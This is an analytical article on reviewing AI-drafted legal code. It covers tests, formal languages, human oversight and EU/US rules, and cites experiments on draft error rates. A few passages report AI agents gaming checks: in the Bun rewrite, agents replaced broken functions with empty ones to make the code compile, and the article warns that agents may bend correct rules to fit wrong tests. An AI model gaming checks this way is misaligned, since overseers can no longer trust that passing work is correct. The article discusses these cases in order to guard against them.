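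MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, converted policies into decision tables using the same standard as the Dutch permit portal. BDO Canada's tool shows a policy analyst the logic of an agency's existing code alongside logic that a model generated directly from the law, and the analyst looks for differences. Where the two versions differ, at least one is likely to be wrong, but the analyst gets no warning if both contain the same misreading.

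Judging a model's output can be hard without a specialist, as one entry shows. Two data scientists had a model calculate SNAP benefits for 259 cases from the District of Columbia. They reported that it wrongly took "shelter costs" to mean rent and utilities instead of only rent. Federal SNAP rules do count utilities as a shelter expense, so the error may have been in the team's data labels rather than the model's interpretation. A SNAP specialist would probably have pointed this out immediately.

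### The wind-turbine notice under paired review

An agency could combine parts of these designs to review the wind-turbine rule. Before the model drafts the rule, a policy expert reads the article and lists its four questions and two outcomes. The expert also writes the five well-chosen test cases and the result the law requires in each. The model then returns an if-then rule and a decision table. Suppose the model has again left out the North Sea exception.

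| Case | Expected result | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Single turbine on land, generates electricity, rotor over 2 m | duty | duty |
| The same, but it does not generate electricity | no duty | no duty |
| The same as the first, but the rotor is 2 m or less | no duty | no duty |
| The same as the first, but in a farm of three or more | no duty | no duty |
| The same as the first, but in the North Sea | no duty | duty |

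The last case fails, and the policy expert sends the draft back. Once somebody has corrected it, all five cases pass.

The developer now reviews the corrected version, in which all four inputs affect the result, and asks what happens if a user leaves a question blank. Graus found that the official models check for an answer before they apply a rule. If the draft instead treats a blank answer about the North Sea as "no", it could report a duty that doesn't exist. The developer can find this problem, but the policy expert should decide how the program handles a blank answer.

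Suppose next that a landowner with two turbines wants to build a third beside them. The developer counts only the existing turbines and concludes that the new one isn't part of a farm of three, so the duty applies. The policy expert also counts the planned turbine and concludes that the duty doesn't apply. Graus's description of the condition fits either reading. The two reviewers would first check the article's definitions and explanatory notes. If those don't settle the question, an official responsible for the rule has to choose a reading and record the reason, and the case goes into the test set. Ad Hoc's approach, in which the policy expert prevails, would be quicker and is probably good enough for a plain misreading, but the expert may not have the authority to settle an open question of law.

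Two policy experts can disagree as well. *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026) gives a small example from outside law. Two specialists reviewed the same eight model-written rules for configuring software. Both accepted six, but one rewrote the other two and finished with eight, while the second marked them as uncertain and finished with six. The two sets did equally well overall, and the expert-reviewed rules beat direct prompting on seven of eight tasks. That is encouraging for expert review, but software can have several equally good settings, whereas two versions of a benefit rule that treat the same household differently can't both be right.

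### Reviewers who start from the draft

The main objection to paired review is that a person who begins with a finished draft may never form an independent view of the law. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, even when there is reason to move further away. A draft gives the reviewer a list of conditions, but nothing on the page shows when one is missing. Fluent wording makes this worse. The Georgetown team found that chatbots gave wrong answers in a confident tone and warned that this could mislead readers without subject expertise. If both reviewers start from the same draft, they may both accept its interpretation of the law.

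None of these projects compared reviewers who had seen a draft with reviewers who worked only from the law, so they don't show how strong the anchoring effect is. The arrest-warrant work does show that an independent version is useful, because the expert's earlier coding of the articles let the researchers see that the draft contained an undertaking and the expert's code did not. In the court-judgment work, the researchers approved a rule that lists all the right factors but appears to require every one of them. Anchoring might explain that, or they might have made the same choice without seeing a draft.

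Supporters of expert review can reply that the policy expert should write the expected results before seeing the draft, as in the wind-turbine example. The draft then fails the North Sea case however convincing it looks, because the check no longer depends on the reviewer noticing an omission. The expert has to work from the law itself, not from a model's summary.

This takes time, as the Italian estimate suggests. The expert can take a quicker precaution by listing the article's conditions before opening the draft. In the wind turbine example, this takes a minute and gives the reviewer four conditions to look for instead of the draft's three.

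Experts can also anchor on the program's answer after the tests have run. If their own answer differs, they may decide that the program must be right and change the expected result. An agency can guard against this by keeping the original answer and requiring a written reason and a second person's agreement for any change. It's also safer to have different people write the list of inputs and the test cases, so that the tests stay independent.

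## The case for tests and formal languages over reading the code

A policy expert who writes down the expected results before reading the draft code has already done much of the legal work. One view is that people should put nearly all their effort into test cases and specifications, and let machines check the code.

A benefits specialist can describe a household with two children and $1,900 a month in earnings and work out what it should receive under the law without reading any code. A computer can then run that case, along with thousands of others, after every change to the program. A person reading the code can follow only a few paths through it and has to start again when somebody edits it.

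Tests need a trusted source of right answers, called a test oracle. Much of the skill in testing lies in finding one, or in working with only a few known answers.

### Checking more cases than anyone could read

A computer can try all 16 combinations for the wind-turbine notice, and it can test much larger rules the same way. The Rules Foundation, a non-profit, has a language for tax and benefit rules called RAC. According to its documentation, *RAC (Rules as Code)*, a compiled RAC program processes about 97 million rows of data per second. At that speed, trying every combination would take about 11 seconds for a rule with 30 yes/no inputs, about three hours for one with 40, and nearly 400 years for one with 60, though complicated rules would take longer.

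Every combination also needs an expected result, and nobody will write a billion of them. A tester can instead state a property, a condition that must hold for a whole group of inputs. For the wind turbine, one property is that no turbine in the North Sea triggers the duty. The turbine is at sea in eight of the 16 combinations, and the draft without the exception reports a duty in one of them, so the check fails.

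Money and dates take too many values to list, but a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can check whole ranges at once by searching for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic conditions. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a pipeline that uses a language model to turn policy documents into rules, validates the rules with a solver, and flags contradictions for analysts to resolve. It also removes near-duplicates, so people have less to read. A solver could find an income for which two rules give different answers, but it can't detect that two consistent rules both misstate the law.

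Testers without a solver concentrate on boundaries. In an example from the RAC documentation, anyone with an income below 20,000 receives 5,000 and everyone else receives nothing. Suppose a draft also pays people with an income of exactly 20,000. If a tester picks 1,000 different whole-number incomes at random between zero and 100,000, the chance of including 20,000 is about 1%. A tester who tries 19,999, 20,000 and 20,001 will find the fault. To set the expected result for 20,000, they also have to check whether the statute says "below 20,000" or "20,000 or less".

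Tests can also check date boundaries, such as the day a new tax rate takes effect. Another RAC example raises a rate from 20% to 22% on January 1, 2025. A person with an income of 50,000 owes 10,000 under the old rate and 11,000 under the new one, so a tester can calculate that person's tax with the rules in force on December 31 and on January 1 to see whether the change takes effect on the right day.

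Mutation analysis checks the tests themselves. A tool makes small deliberate changes to the program, such as removing a condition, and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, a case is probably missing. If the wind-turbine tests lacked the North Sea case, the tool could remove that exception and every test would still pass, which would show the tester the gap. But if the draft never contained the exception, the tool has nothing to remove and gives no warning. *AI-Driven Statutory Reasoning via Software Engineering Methods* (2024) applies testing methods like this one to statutes. It assumes that the facts are clear and leaves aside terms open to interpretation.

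If nobody has a list of right answers, two teams can code the same law separately, run both programs on the same households, and have people review only the households where the results differ. Graus ran this kind of comparison, with the government's permit models as the second version. An agency would have to pay to have the law coded twice, although AI drafting makes the second version cheaper.

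### Languages that follow the legal text

Someone still has to approve the rule's content. Gorissen argues in *Why have a rules-as-code programming language now that AI solved coding?* that models have made it easy to write law as code and that the bottleneck is now auditing the result. A tax rule in Python is readable to Python programmers, but not to the regulator who issued it or the compliance officer who has to vouch for it. He proposes changing the programming language so that the people responsible for the rule can read it.

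Catala, the language of the French housing-benefit project, does this partly through layout, with each passage of law next to its code. It also follows the way statutes handle exceptions. A statute may state a general rule in one paragraph and an exception several paragraphs later. In an ordinary programming language, the programmer often merges the two into one nested condition, which a lawyer must then untangle. In Catala, the programmer can write each part beside its own paragraph and declare that the exception overrides the rule. If two exceptions apply to the same case and neither has priority, the program stops with an error instead of choosing one.

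L4, from the company Legalese, tries to make the code itself read like a legal text. Gorissen, in *From Vibes to Verification*, gives a rule under which a person qualifies for benefits if they are a citizen, have lived in the country for at least five years and have not lost their eligibility through disqualification. In the same style, the wind-turbine rule would look roughly like this:

```
GIVEN turbine IS A Turbine
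DECIDE `the builder must inform the authorities` IF
    turbine `generates electricity`
    AND turbine `has a rotor over 2 metres across`
    AND NOT turbine `is in a farm of three or more`
    AND NOT turbine `is in the North Sea`
```

A lawyer can compare these four conditions with the article without learning to program. The author can also write expected results beside the rule, which L4's tools test, showing which conditions a case met. L4 also has a form for stating who must perform a duty, by when, and what follows if they don't. In Gorissen's example, a tenant has seven days to pay the rent, after which the landlord may issue a notice of breach.

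Readable names can hide an interpretive choice, though. The phrase "has resided for at least 5 years" reads like a statute, but it doesn't show whether a year abroad interrupts the five years. Another part of the program may settle that, which the lawyer then has to find and read too. Or the program may ask applicants whether they meet the requirement, leaving them to interpret the law without realizing it. L4's type checker can reject a date where the rule needs an amount of money, but it can't detect that the five years should be three.

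Gorissen works for the company that sells L4 services, and neither of his articles reports a test in which lawyers looked for errors in L4 code. Automatic detection of contradictions and gaps is still in development. He argues only partly against reading the code, because he wants the owners of the rule to read it, while the strictest supporters of testing would rather nobody had to.

### PolicyEngine's separated agents

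PolicyEngine (2025), a non-profit that builds open-source models of tax and benefit rules, has a workflow close to the stricter view. In August 2025 it published instructions for a team of agents, each an instance of Anthropic's Claude model with one job. One agent collects the official documents. Another writes tests from those documents without access to the code, and a third writes the rules without access to the tests. A reviewing agent then gets everything, and a supervising agent coordinates the work.

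The separation is meant to prevent a common and sometimes unintentional form of cheating. A programmer who knows that a test expects $291 for a certain household can adjust the code until it returns $291, without making it correct for other households. Similarly, someone who reads the code before writing tests may write tests that expect whatever the code already does.

By October 2025, PolicyEngine had expanded its team of agents for country models to 15, including one that checks citations and another that looks for inconsistencies between programmes. Its testing guide calls for unit tests of individual variables and an integration test. Under another set of its instructions, the agent keeps a proposed change in draft by default and waits for the automated tests before marking it ready.

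Tests that cover one benefit at a time can miss errors in how benefits interact. Suppose one benefit falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar of earnings, and a second falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar of total income, which includes the first benefit. If a worker earns $100 more, the first benefit falls by $50. Total income rises by only $50, so the second benefit should fall by $25, and the worker keeps $25. If the code for the second benefit ignores the first, the second falls by $50 and the worker keeps nothing, though the code for each benefit could pass its own tests.

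PolicyEngine has seen agents make this kind of error. *AI Enters the Picture*, a book chapter about the organisation, describes a trial in which agents divided policy research among themselves. They matched manual work on standard analyses such as poverty rates. But when two British benefits affected each other, the agents coded each one correctly and missed the interaction. The chapter concludes that people should remain responsible for judgement calls.

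The published instructions promise "unprecedented accuracy", but neither they nor the chapter gives an error rate for the agents' code, so it is unclear how many errors the separation prevents. The August 2025 description also assigns no task to a policy expert. Claude writes both the tests and the rules, working from documents it collected.

### The Rules Foundation's three tiers

The Rules Foundation (2026) gives outside experts a larger role. Its winter 2026 roadmap includes three tiers of checks on coded law: automated tests; "oracle checks", which compare the program's results with a trusted source, such as an existing tax calculator; and code review by language models.

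The second tier would probably catch a wrong tax rate, because an established calculator would give a different amount. But existing calculators may not yet cover a tax that starts next year. A model reviewer would then be the only one of the three tiers that could compare the code with the law, unless a person had written the expected results for the automated tests.

The foundation expects volunteer lawyers and policy analysts to review and improve the coded rules, and government bodies such as the tax agency to validate the interpretations. It lists as untested the assumption that agencies will share those interpretations. Like PolicyEngine, it gives no accuracy figure. It names PolicyEngine as a future user of its rules. If PolicyEngine adopts them, a match between the two will no longer be independent evidence that either is right.

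### What Bun had and a new statute lacks

Machine checking has gone much further in ordinary software. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, has over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. He used up to 64 instances of a pre-release Claude model at once, and the rewrite took 11 days in May 2026 and about $165,000 worth of computing at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns both Bun and Claude, so this isn't an independent account.

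He first worked out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three files. For each file, one agent wrote the new version and two others looked for faults. None of the code worked at first. The agents then fixed compiler errors and went through Bun's existing tests until every one passed on all six platforms.

Those tests made the port possible. They are in TypeScript, so they could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On one platform, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million checks, or 2.6 for every line of the original program. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 within two days of the first full run. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running before he merged the new version.

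Besides watching the test results, he read much of the code himself, with the old and new versions side by side. When the agents got code to compile by replacing broken functions with empty ones, he changed their instructions.

Even so, 19 known regressions got through, though the team has since fixed them all. In one, a step ran in the debug version but was missing from the released program. In another, the agents copied an old off-by-one error from Zig and left a placeholder number in the code that made the error much easier to trigger. An agency that moved an old benefits system to a new language in this way could expect similar errors. If the old program implemented the law incorrectly, a faithful copy would too, and every comparison between the two would pass.

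Sumner could settle most questions about what Bun should do by looking at what it already did. A new statute doesn't come with a working program or a million checks. Under the Medicaid work requirement in H.R.1, a tester can easily write cases with 79 and 80 hours of work. A case in which a person becomes exempt on the 15th of the month is harder, because the tester has to find the right result in the law or ask an official to decide.

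Amendments suit this method better. The work requirement applies to certain adults, so a state could run the old and new versions of its Medicaid software on children's past cases and expect identical results. Any difference would need an explanation. The old version's results can be used to check everything the amendment leaves alone, and people can concentrate their legal work on the rest.

### When the tests are wrong

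Expected results can also contain errors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports problems in a widely used set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. In each task, a model is given a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests are then run to check the fix. Three experts had independently reviewed each task before the set's release in 2024.

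OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%). Flawed tasks were probably overrepresented in this sample, because models will keep failing a task whose test is broken. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, about 16% of all 500 would be flawed.

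| Flaw | Share of audited tasks | Example from the audit | What it could look like in benefit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test too narrow | 35.5% | The test requires a function name that the description doesn't mention | The test rejects a correct program because it stores household size under another name |
| Test too wide | 18.8% | The test covers three faults, and the description only one | The test expects a rule from a memo that the coder never received |

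The remaining 5.1% had other problems. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks too, according to NeuronFeed.

Most of these flaws cause a test to reject good code. The failure at least draws attention, and a person who investigates can correct the test. But an agent told to keep editing until everything passes may instead change a correct rule to match a wrong expected result. The audit is less informative about tests that accept bad code, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed. Such tests are more dangerous for a benefits agency, since nobody has a reason to investigate a pass.

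OpenAI had also found task descriptions in the original, larger SWE-bench that had several valid readings, with tests that accepted only one. Legal tests can easily have the same fault. If the law doesn't say whether a planned turbine counts towards a wind farm of three, whoever writes the test's expected result decides, and they may have no more authority to do so than the coder.

The tests and the code can also contain the same mistake. PolicyEngine's separation of the two agents keeps the coding agent from copying the expected results, but both use the same documents. If those documents had included the French ministerial order with the misprinted amount, both agents would probably have copied the misprint, and the test would have passed.

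A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the code misreads 5% of provisions, the tests cover every provision, and they also misread 5%. If the two sets of misreadings are unrelated, both are wrong on

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$$

of provisions, so the tests expose at least 95% of the errors in the code. Now suppose that half of each 5% comes from passages that lead both agents to the same wrong reading. Both are then wrong on at least 2.5% of provisions, and the tests expose no more than half of the errors. A thousand extra test cases from the same agent wouldn't help much, because they would repeat its misreadings.

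An agency needs some expected test results from people or records that don't rely on the same reading of the documents as the code does. For an established benefit, it could use appeal decisions or cases that specialists have worked out by hand. A new statute has no appeal decisions yet, so specialists have to work out all of these independent results.

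## The case that a required human check gives false assurance

Specialists write expected results or sign off code to catch a machine's mistakes, and many governments now require this kind of human check when they use algorithms. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks the requirement can do harm because it encourages people to trust a system that nobody has shown to be safe.

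*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Fourteen let a machine advise but stress that an official may depart from its advice. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human input.

All three approaches leave gaps. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having a clerk click "approve". An official with discretion may follow bad advice or overrule good advice. Asking for meaningful input achieves little if the official can't tell good advice from bad. Green concludes from the evidence that people generally can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also thinks that designing the oversight better would help only to a limited extent.

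Green argues that requiring human oversight that doesn't work makes a faulty system look legitimate and lets the people responsible for it avoid blame. Suppose a vendor sells a county a tool that flags SNAP applications as likely fraud, and it wrongly flags many households with irregular wages. The vendor can point out that a caseworker makes every decision. The county keeps using the tool and can blame the caseworker, who had ten minutes per file and no way to see why the tool had flagged it.

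Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show with empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process.

This would be hard to apply to every coded rule, because benefit thresholds change often and states already face a tight deadline for the new Medicaid work requirement. An agency could more realistically seek approval for its review process and publish the evidence supporting that process.

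### From case files to code

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a specific decision. Reviewing a program before anyone uses it to decide cases is a different task, and some of Green's objections apply less to it.

The clearest difference between reviewing a program and reviewing individual cases is time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that people who oversee automated systems such as Gmail's spam protection work on a tight schedule with many cases to review. If an exception in a benefit rule applies to 1,000 applicants a year, spending three minutes on each file would take 50 hours. An agency could instead spend those hours reviewing the program. The reviewer could run it on invented households, change one fact at a time and ask a colleague about any surprising result. A caseworker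 with one family's file and a recommendation can do little of this.

A code review either catches an error for every affected applicant or misses it for all of them. If a program omits an exception that applies to 1,000 applicants, and caseworkers checking individual results notice half of the wrong ones, about 500 applicants still get the right decision. A code reviewer with a 50% chance of noticing the omission protects either all 1,000 or none. The expected number of correct decisions is the same, but when the reviewer misses the omission, the program repeats the error in every case and no disagreement between caseworkers draws attention to it. Once somebody does find the error, one correction fixes all future decisions, and the agency can rerun the old ones.

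Experiments on over-reliance in code review can test whether Green's doubts about people's ability apply here. His point about blame applies almost unchanged. If a policy expert signs off a draft they had no time to check, the vendor can say that the agency approved it, and the agency can say that the expert did. Even without language models, Colorado's benefits software and Australia's Robodebt debt-recovery scheme both went into use with rules that misstated the law.

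Green is more favourable to automating decisions that need little discretion. On that view, a program can check the size of a turbine's rotor but shouldn't judge a tree's historical value, however carefully people review the code.

### Interpretations that courts and officials can't reopen

Even a reviewer who finds every error can approve a rule that later becomes wrong without anyone editing it. Diver argues that legislators can't settle in advance how people will understand a rule, or how its meaning will shift as society changes. Courts and officials settle its meaning when they apply it to a case. In his view this openness is part of how law works, and a computer scientist who treats it as a defect has misunderstood it. It also lets people affected by a rule argue about what it ought to mean in their circumstances, rather than simply having to obey it.

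The wind-turbine notice shows how a program can close off such an argument. One of its questions is whether the new turbine is part of a farm of three or more. A landowner who already has two derelict turbines that will never run again could reasonably argue that they don't count. But the screen offers only "yes" and "no", and whoever coded the question probably never considered that case.

Diver adds that people may treat the result of a benefits calculator as legally accurate even when it isn't, and that the questions on the screen shape how they understand their position. This does little harm in a tool that helps drafters look for gaps in a bill, but it matters more when a government uses the code to deliver a service, and most when the code itself is the law and enforces itself. Diver thinks very few projects aim for that last use, and that some rules-as-code work could strengthen legal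 protection. Waddington, whom he quotes, wants computers to help people with the law while people make the decisions.

The objection applies to hand-written programs too, and to some extent to paper manuals. A caseworker who follows a manual isn't free to reinterpret the statute for each household, and shouldn't be, because households with the same facts should get the same answer. But a caseworker who meets an odd case can ask a supervisor before deciding it. Software needs an equivalent, such as a way for an official to set the result aside and record why.

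The agency also needs a record that links each interpretive choice to the code that implements it. If a court later rules that derelict turbines don't count, the agency can use the record to find the condition, change it and identify the earlier decisions that depended on it. AI drafting makes this record more important because a model can make many such choices in an afternoon without anyone noticing.

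### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is one of the best-known oversight requirements. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For some systems that identify people by biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm each match separately.

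Article 14 sets no standard for how many errors overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise their own automation bias. An overseer could understand automation bias well and still approve a wrong result.

The article doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed it, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The article will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms the 2027 date in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The Act's high-risk areas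 include deciding who is eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services", according to ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*.

A benefits program is therefore a likely candidate if it counts as an AI system. Under the Act, an AI system must *infer* how to produce its output. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". An agency with an AI-drafted Python program could argue that legislators wrote the rules, its own staff approved the code, and the program only applies fixed conditions. Official guidelines, as summarised by National Law Review, support this position because they exclude systems that carry out predefined instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling.

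Someone who wants the Act to apply would start with the word "solely". If a language model chose a condition and no reviewer noticed the choice, it's hard to argue that people alone defined the rule. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) also offer some support, because they say that the definition covers both building and using a system, and that a feature may be present in only one of those phases. Inference during drafting may therefore be enough to meet the definition.

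That seems a stretch for an ordinary program. The guidelines discuss a system's own capability to infer, and the model that writes the program is separate from it. The model is clearly an AI system, but it doesn't assess anyone's eligibility. Still, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Whether code counts as an AI system may depend more on the programming method than on who drafted it. The Commission's guidelines treat some systems that reason from rules encoded by human experts as AI, including expert systems and deductive engines. A benefit rule that a lawyer and a programmer wrote by hand in Prolog might therefore count as an AI system, while an AI-drafted Python version might not. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticized an earlier draft of the guidelines for seeming to magnify the contradictions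 in recital 12.

Even if Article 14 applied to AI-drafted code, it would cover oversight while the code is in use. An official would need a way to override a wrong refusal, which would partly answer Diver's objection. But the article wouldn't require anyone to compare the code with the statute before release.

### What American rules require

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the director of the White House budget office, is the US government's main policy on its own use of AI. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. AI used this way in decisions about critical federal benefits is presumed to be high-impact.

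The agency must test such a system before deployment and write an impact assessment. An agency reviewer who took no part in development must examine the assessment, and the person accepting the risk must sign it. The agency must also train and assess the system's operators and, when appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer has waived the requirement.

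The memorandum avoids one weakness that Green's argument exposes, because AI can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. An agency therefore can't escape the rules by adding a human reviewer. The independent review and the signature also resemble parts of Green's remedy. But the memorandum sets no minimum for the errors that overseers must find, and it lets the public comment without requiring public approval.

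It probably doesn't cover the finished program. It excludes systems whose behaviour is "defined only by human-defined rules", and in a larger system it covers only the functions that implement or rely on AI. A program that runs without a model has no such functions, even though a language model wrote it.

However, the drafting tool is AI, and the code is its output. If staff check the code carefully, an agency can say that its decisions rest on a rule its own people adopted. That is harder to claim if staff approve the code without reading it, because the model's output then decides the cases. The argument that the memorandum applies is therefore strongest when staff review the code least, but a cautious agency would follow the memorandum's practices whether or not it applies.

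None of this binds the states, which run SNAP, because the memorandum covers only federal agencies. States can consult voluntary guidance such as the Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (2026), which is about AI that acts with little human involvement. The federal regulation on state systems, 7 CFR 277.18, is more important for SNAP code.

The regulation's text in the eCFR doesn't mention AI, so its testing requirements apply whether a person or an AI wrote the code. A state must test "all aspects of program eligibility" and show that the system's decisions follow federal law and approved state policy. A program could match its specification and still fail that standard. The test plan must set out how officials will sign off the results. The Food and Nutrition Service can take part in user acceptance testing, run its own tests and order repeat tests after significant changes.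 If an approved purchase doesn't meet the requirements, it can suspend or refuse federal money, which normally covers half of development costs.

Before the rule became final, the Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) received six comments warning that requiring its approval of test plans and of each step towards release would mean more work, delays and higher costs for states. FNS replied that Congress wanted closer federal review of major new systems. It also says that reviewers should use its system checklist during planning and development, so a state can compare a design with SNAP policy before a person or a model writes the code.

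Whether a state needs federal approval depends largely on cost, which could become a problem with AI drafts. A state needs prior approval for a project expected to cost $6 million or more, or for buying more than $1 million of equipment or services without competition. If AI drafting cuts the cost of a change from $7 million to $5 million, the project falls below the main threshold, although a mistake would affect just as many households. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring a planning document for software enhancements that substantially increase risk, cost or functionality. But the testing conditions are tied to funding under an approved plan, so it's less clear how they apply to a small change that didn't need a plan.

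The prior-approval process can also give false assurance. If the Food and Nutrition Service doesn't respond within 60 days of acknowledging a state's request, the request provisionally meets the prior-approval requirement. The state still has to comply with the other federal rules, but it can truthfully say that its project has provisional approval even if no federal reviewer has examined it.

### An imperfect check with a known detection rate

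Defenders of human review can reply that a reviewer who finds some errors is better than no reviewer. Suppose tests find a share $t$ of the errors in a draft, and reviewers then find a share $d$ of those that remain. The residual errors are

$$(1-t)(1-d)$$

of the original number. Here is what happens to a set of drafts with 100 errors between them, using made-up rates.

| Arrangement | Found by tests | Found by reviewers, of the rest | Errors left |
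|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 60% | none | 40 |
| The same tests, then review | 60% | 30% | 28 |
| Weaker tests, then review | 40% | 30% | 42 |

Even a reviewer who misses most of the errors reduces the total from 40 to 28. But if the agency relies on the review and cuts back on testing until the tests find less than about 43% of the errors, more errors will remain than with the original tests and no reviewer.

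Green's worry about false assurance applies to the last row. If the agency believes its reviewers catch 90% of the remaining errors, it will expect six to be left after review and see no reason to restore the tests, even though 42 are actually left. The same could happen if confidence in review led an agency to accept drafts with far more errors.

So the reply depends on measuring the detection rate. One method is to plant known errors in a draft and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 12 of 20, the estimated rate is 60%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones, because reviewers who find every altered dollar amount may still overlook a missing exception.

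Green could accept much of this, because he also asks for evidence that oversight works. Until that evidence exists, Green would keep the algorithm out of use, whereas a defender of review might let an agency start with a simple rule, full testing and a promise to measure whether review works. The defender's case is stronger for legal code because the agency usually has to program the new rule somehow, and few agencies know how many errors their staff miss in hand-written code either. An agency could have one team code a rule by hand and another correct an AI draft, then test both versions on the same cases, with answers worked out independently, and count the errors left in each.

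## How often AI drafts get the law wrong

An agency that wants to compare hand-coding with correcting AI drafts needs a rough idea of how many errors the drafts contain. Researchers have tried to measure this in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. Some run the draft on test cases, some compare it with an expert's version, and some check only that it is well formed.

In 2023, Janatian and co-authors had GPT-4 turn legislation into structured rules for legal decision support. According to Graus, evaluators rated 60% of the output as good as or better than hand-made versions. Later experiments cover more kinds of law. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (Singhal and Breaux, 2025) uses US state laws on when a company must tell people about a data breach. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) uses the complaint-handling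 rules in Australia's telecoms code. Lorenzo and colleagues had models translate French tax and benefit law into Catala.

| Experiment | Model | What it drafted | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Government Hub | GPT-4o | A Python script for one Georgia SNAP rule | The team's own judgement | Partly correct at best |
| Singhal and Breaux | GPT-4o | Python records of breach-notification laws | Every recorded detail matches a hand-made record | 40% of paragraphs on the first attempt |
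| Horner and colleagues | Several, including GPT-4o and o3 | Logical rules on complaints | Same conditions and conclusion as an expert's rule | At best 69% of the expert's rules |
| Lorenzo and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and smaller open models | Catala code | Valid syntax and similarity to hand-written code | Up to 93% valid, correctness not tested |
| Graus | GPT-5.1, reasoning off | Dutch permit rules | Same result as the official model on each test input | 51–53% of inputs on average |

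Only Graus ran the drafts on thousands of cases, so that experiment comes closest to measuring what would happen to applicants.

### Agreement with the Dutch permit models

Of the 95 official models, 50 determine which duty, such as getting a permit or notifying the authorities, applies to an activity. The other 45 check whether a permit application or a notification meets the submission requirements. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 drafted each model five times under each of four conditions, producing 1,900 drafts.

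Every prompt contained the legal text and one worked example, which changed from run to run. One condition added nothing else, a second added labels marking who does what to whom, a third added the official model's list of inputs and possible outcomes, and a fourth added both the labels and the list. The list helped most, making the drafts' structure 37% more similar to the official version for the duty models and 54% more similar for the submission models. Without it, GPT-5.1 tended to include too many inputs. Its duty models had 14 on average, compared with between nine and ten in the official ones.

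Graus could compare results only where the draft and the official model used the same inputs, so the outcome tests cover only drafts that had the list. The tests also cover only the 58 official models simple enough to run on every combination of inputs, which gave 13,080 combinations in total.

| Kind of model | Number tested | Agreement, with the list | Agreement, with list and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
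| Which duty applies | 24 | 40.2% | 42.6% |
| Whether submission requirements are met | 34 | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| All | 58 | 51.3% | 53.1% |

These are averages over models, so a rule with eight combinations counts as much as one with a thousand. An average of 60% looks poor, since a program that answered yes or no at random would agree with a submission model about half the time, but individual drafts ranged from perfect to wrong on most inputs.

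The duty models look worse than they should because 17 of the 24 official models contain an input called "fixed value FALSE". This input is always false, and the official model uses it to return a constant outcome instead of applying a real rule. Nothing in the legislation corresponds to it, so GPT-5.1 could only guess its purpose. The tests tried every combination of inputs, so they probably also set this one to true and included cases that never occur on the portal.

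Without those 17 models, agreement on the remaining seven duty models is 57.3% with the list and labels. Combining them with the submission models gives

$$\frac{34 \times 60.4\% + 7 \times 57.3\%}{41} \approx 60\%.$$

The placeholders lower the overall average by about seven percentage points. Even with them excluded, the typical draft gives a wrong answer for two combinations in five.

Graus calls the measure conservative, partly because it ignores the links between facts and so includes combinations that hardly anyone will enter. It is plausible that the drafts do better on ordinary cases, and applicants would then get more right answers than the average implies. But Graus had no data on what users of the portal enter, and a draft could equally fail on the most common case.

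Other features of the experiment make the drafts look better. The 37 untested models include those with too many inputs to test every combination, and larger rules are presumably harder to draft. The tested drafts also started from the official list of inputs, and nobody measured how often a draft written from the legal text alone gives the right result.

### Five attempts and no way to choose

Changing only the worked example in the prompt could make a draft much better or worse. When the prompt included the list and labels, at least one of the five drafts matched the official model on every input for 19 of the 58 models (33%), and on at least 90% of inputs for 29 (50%).

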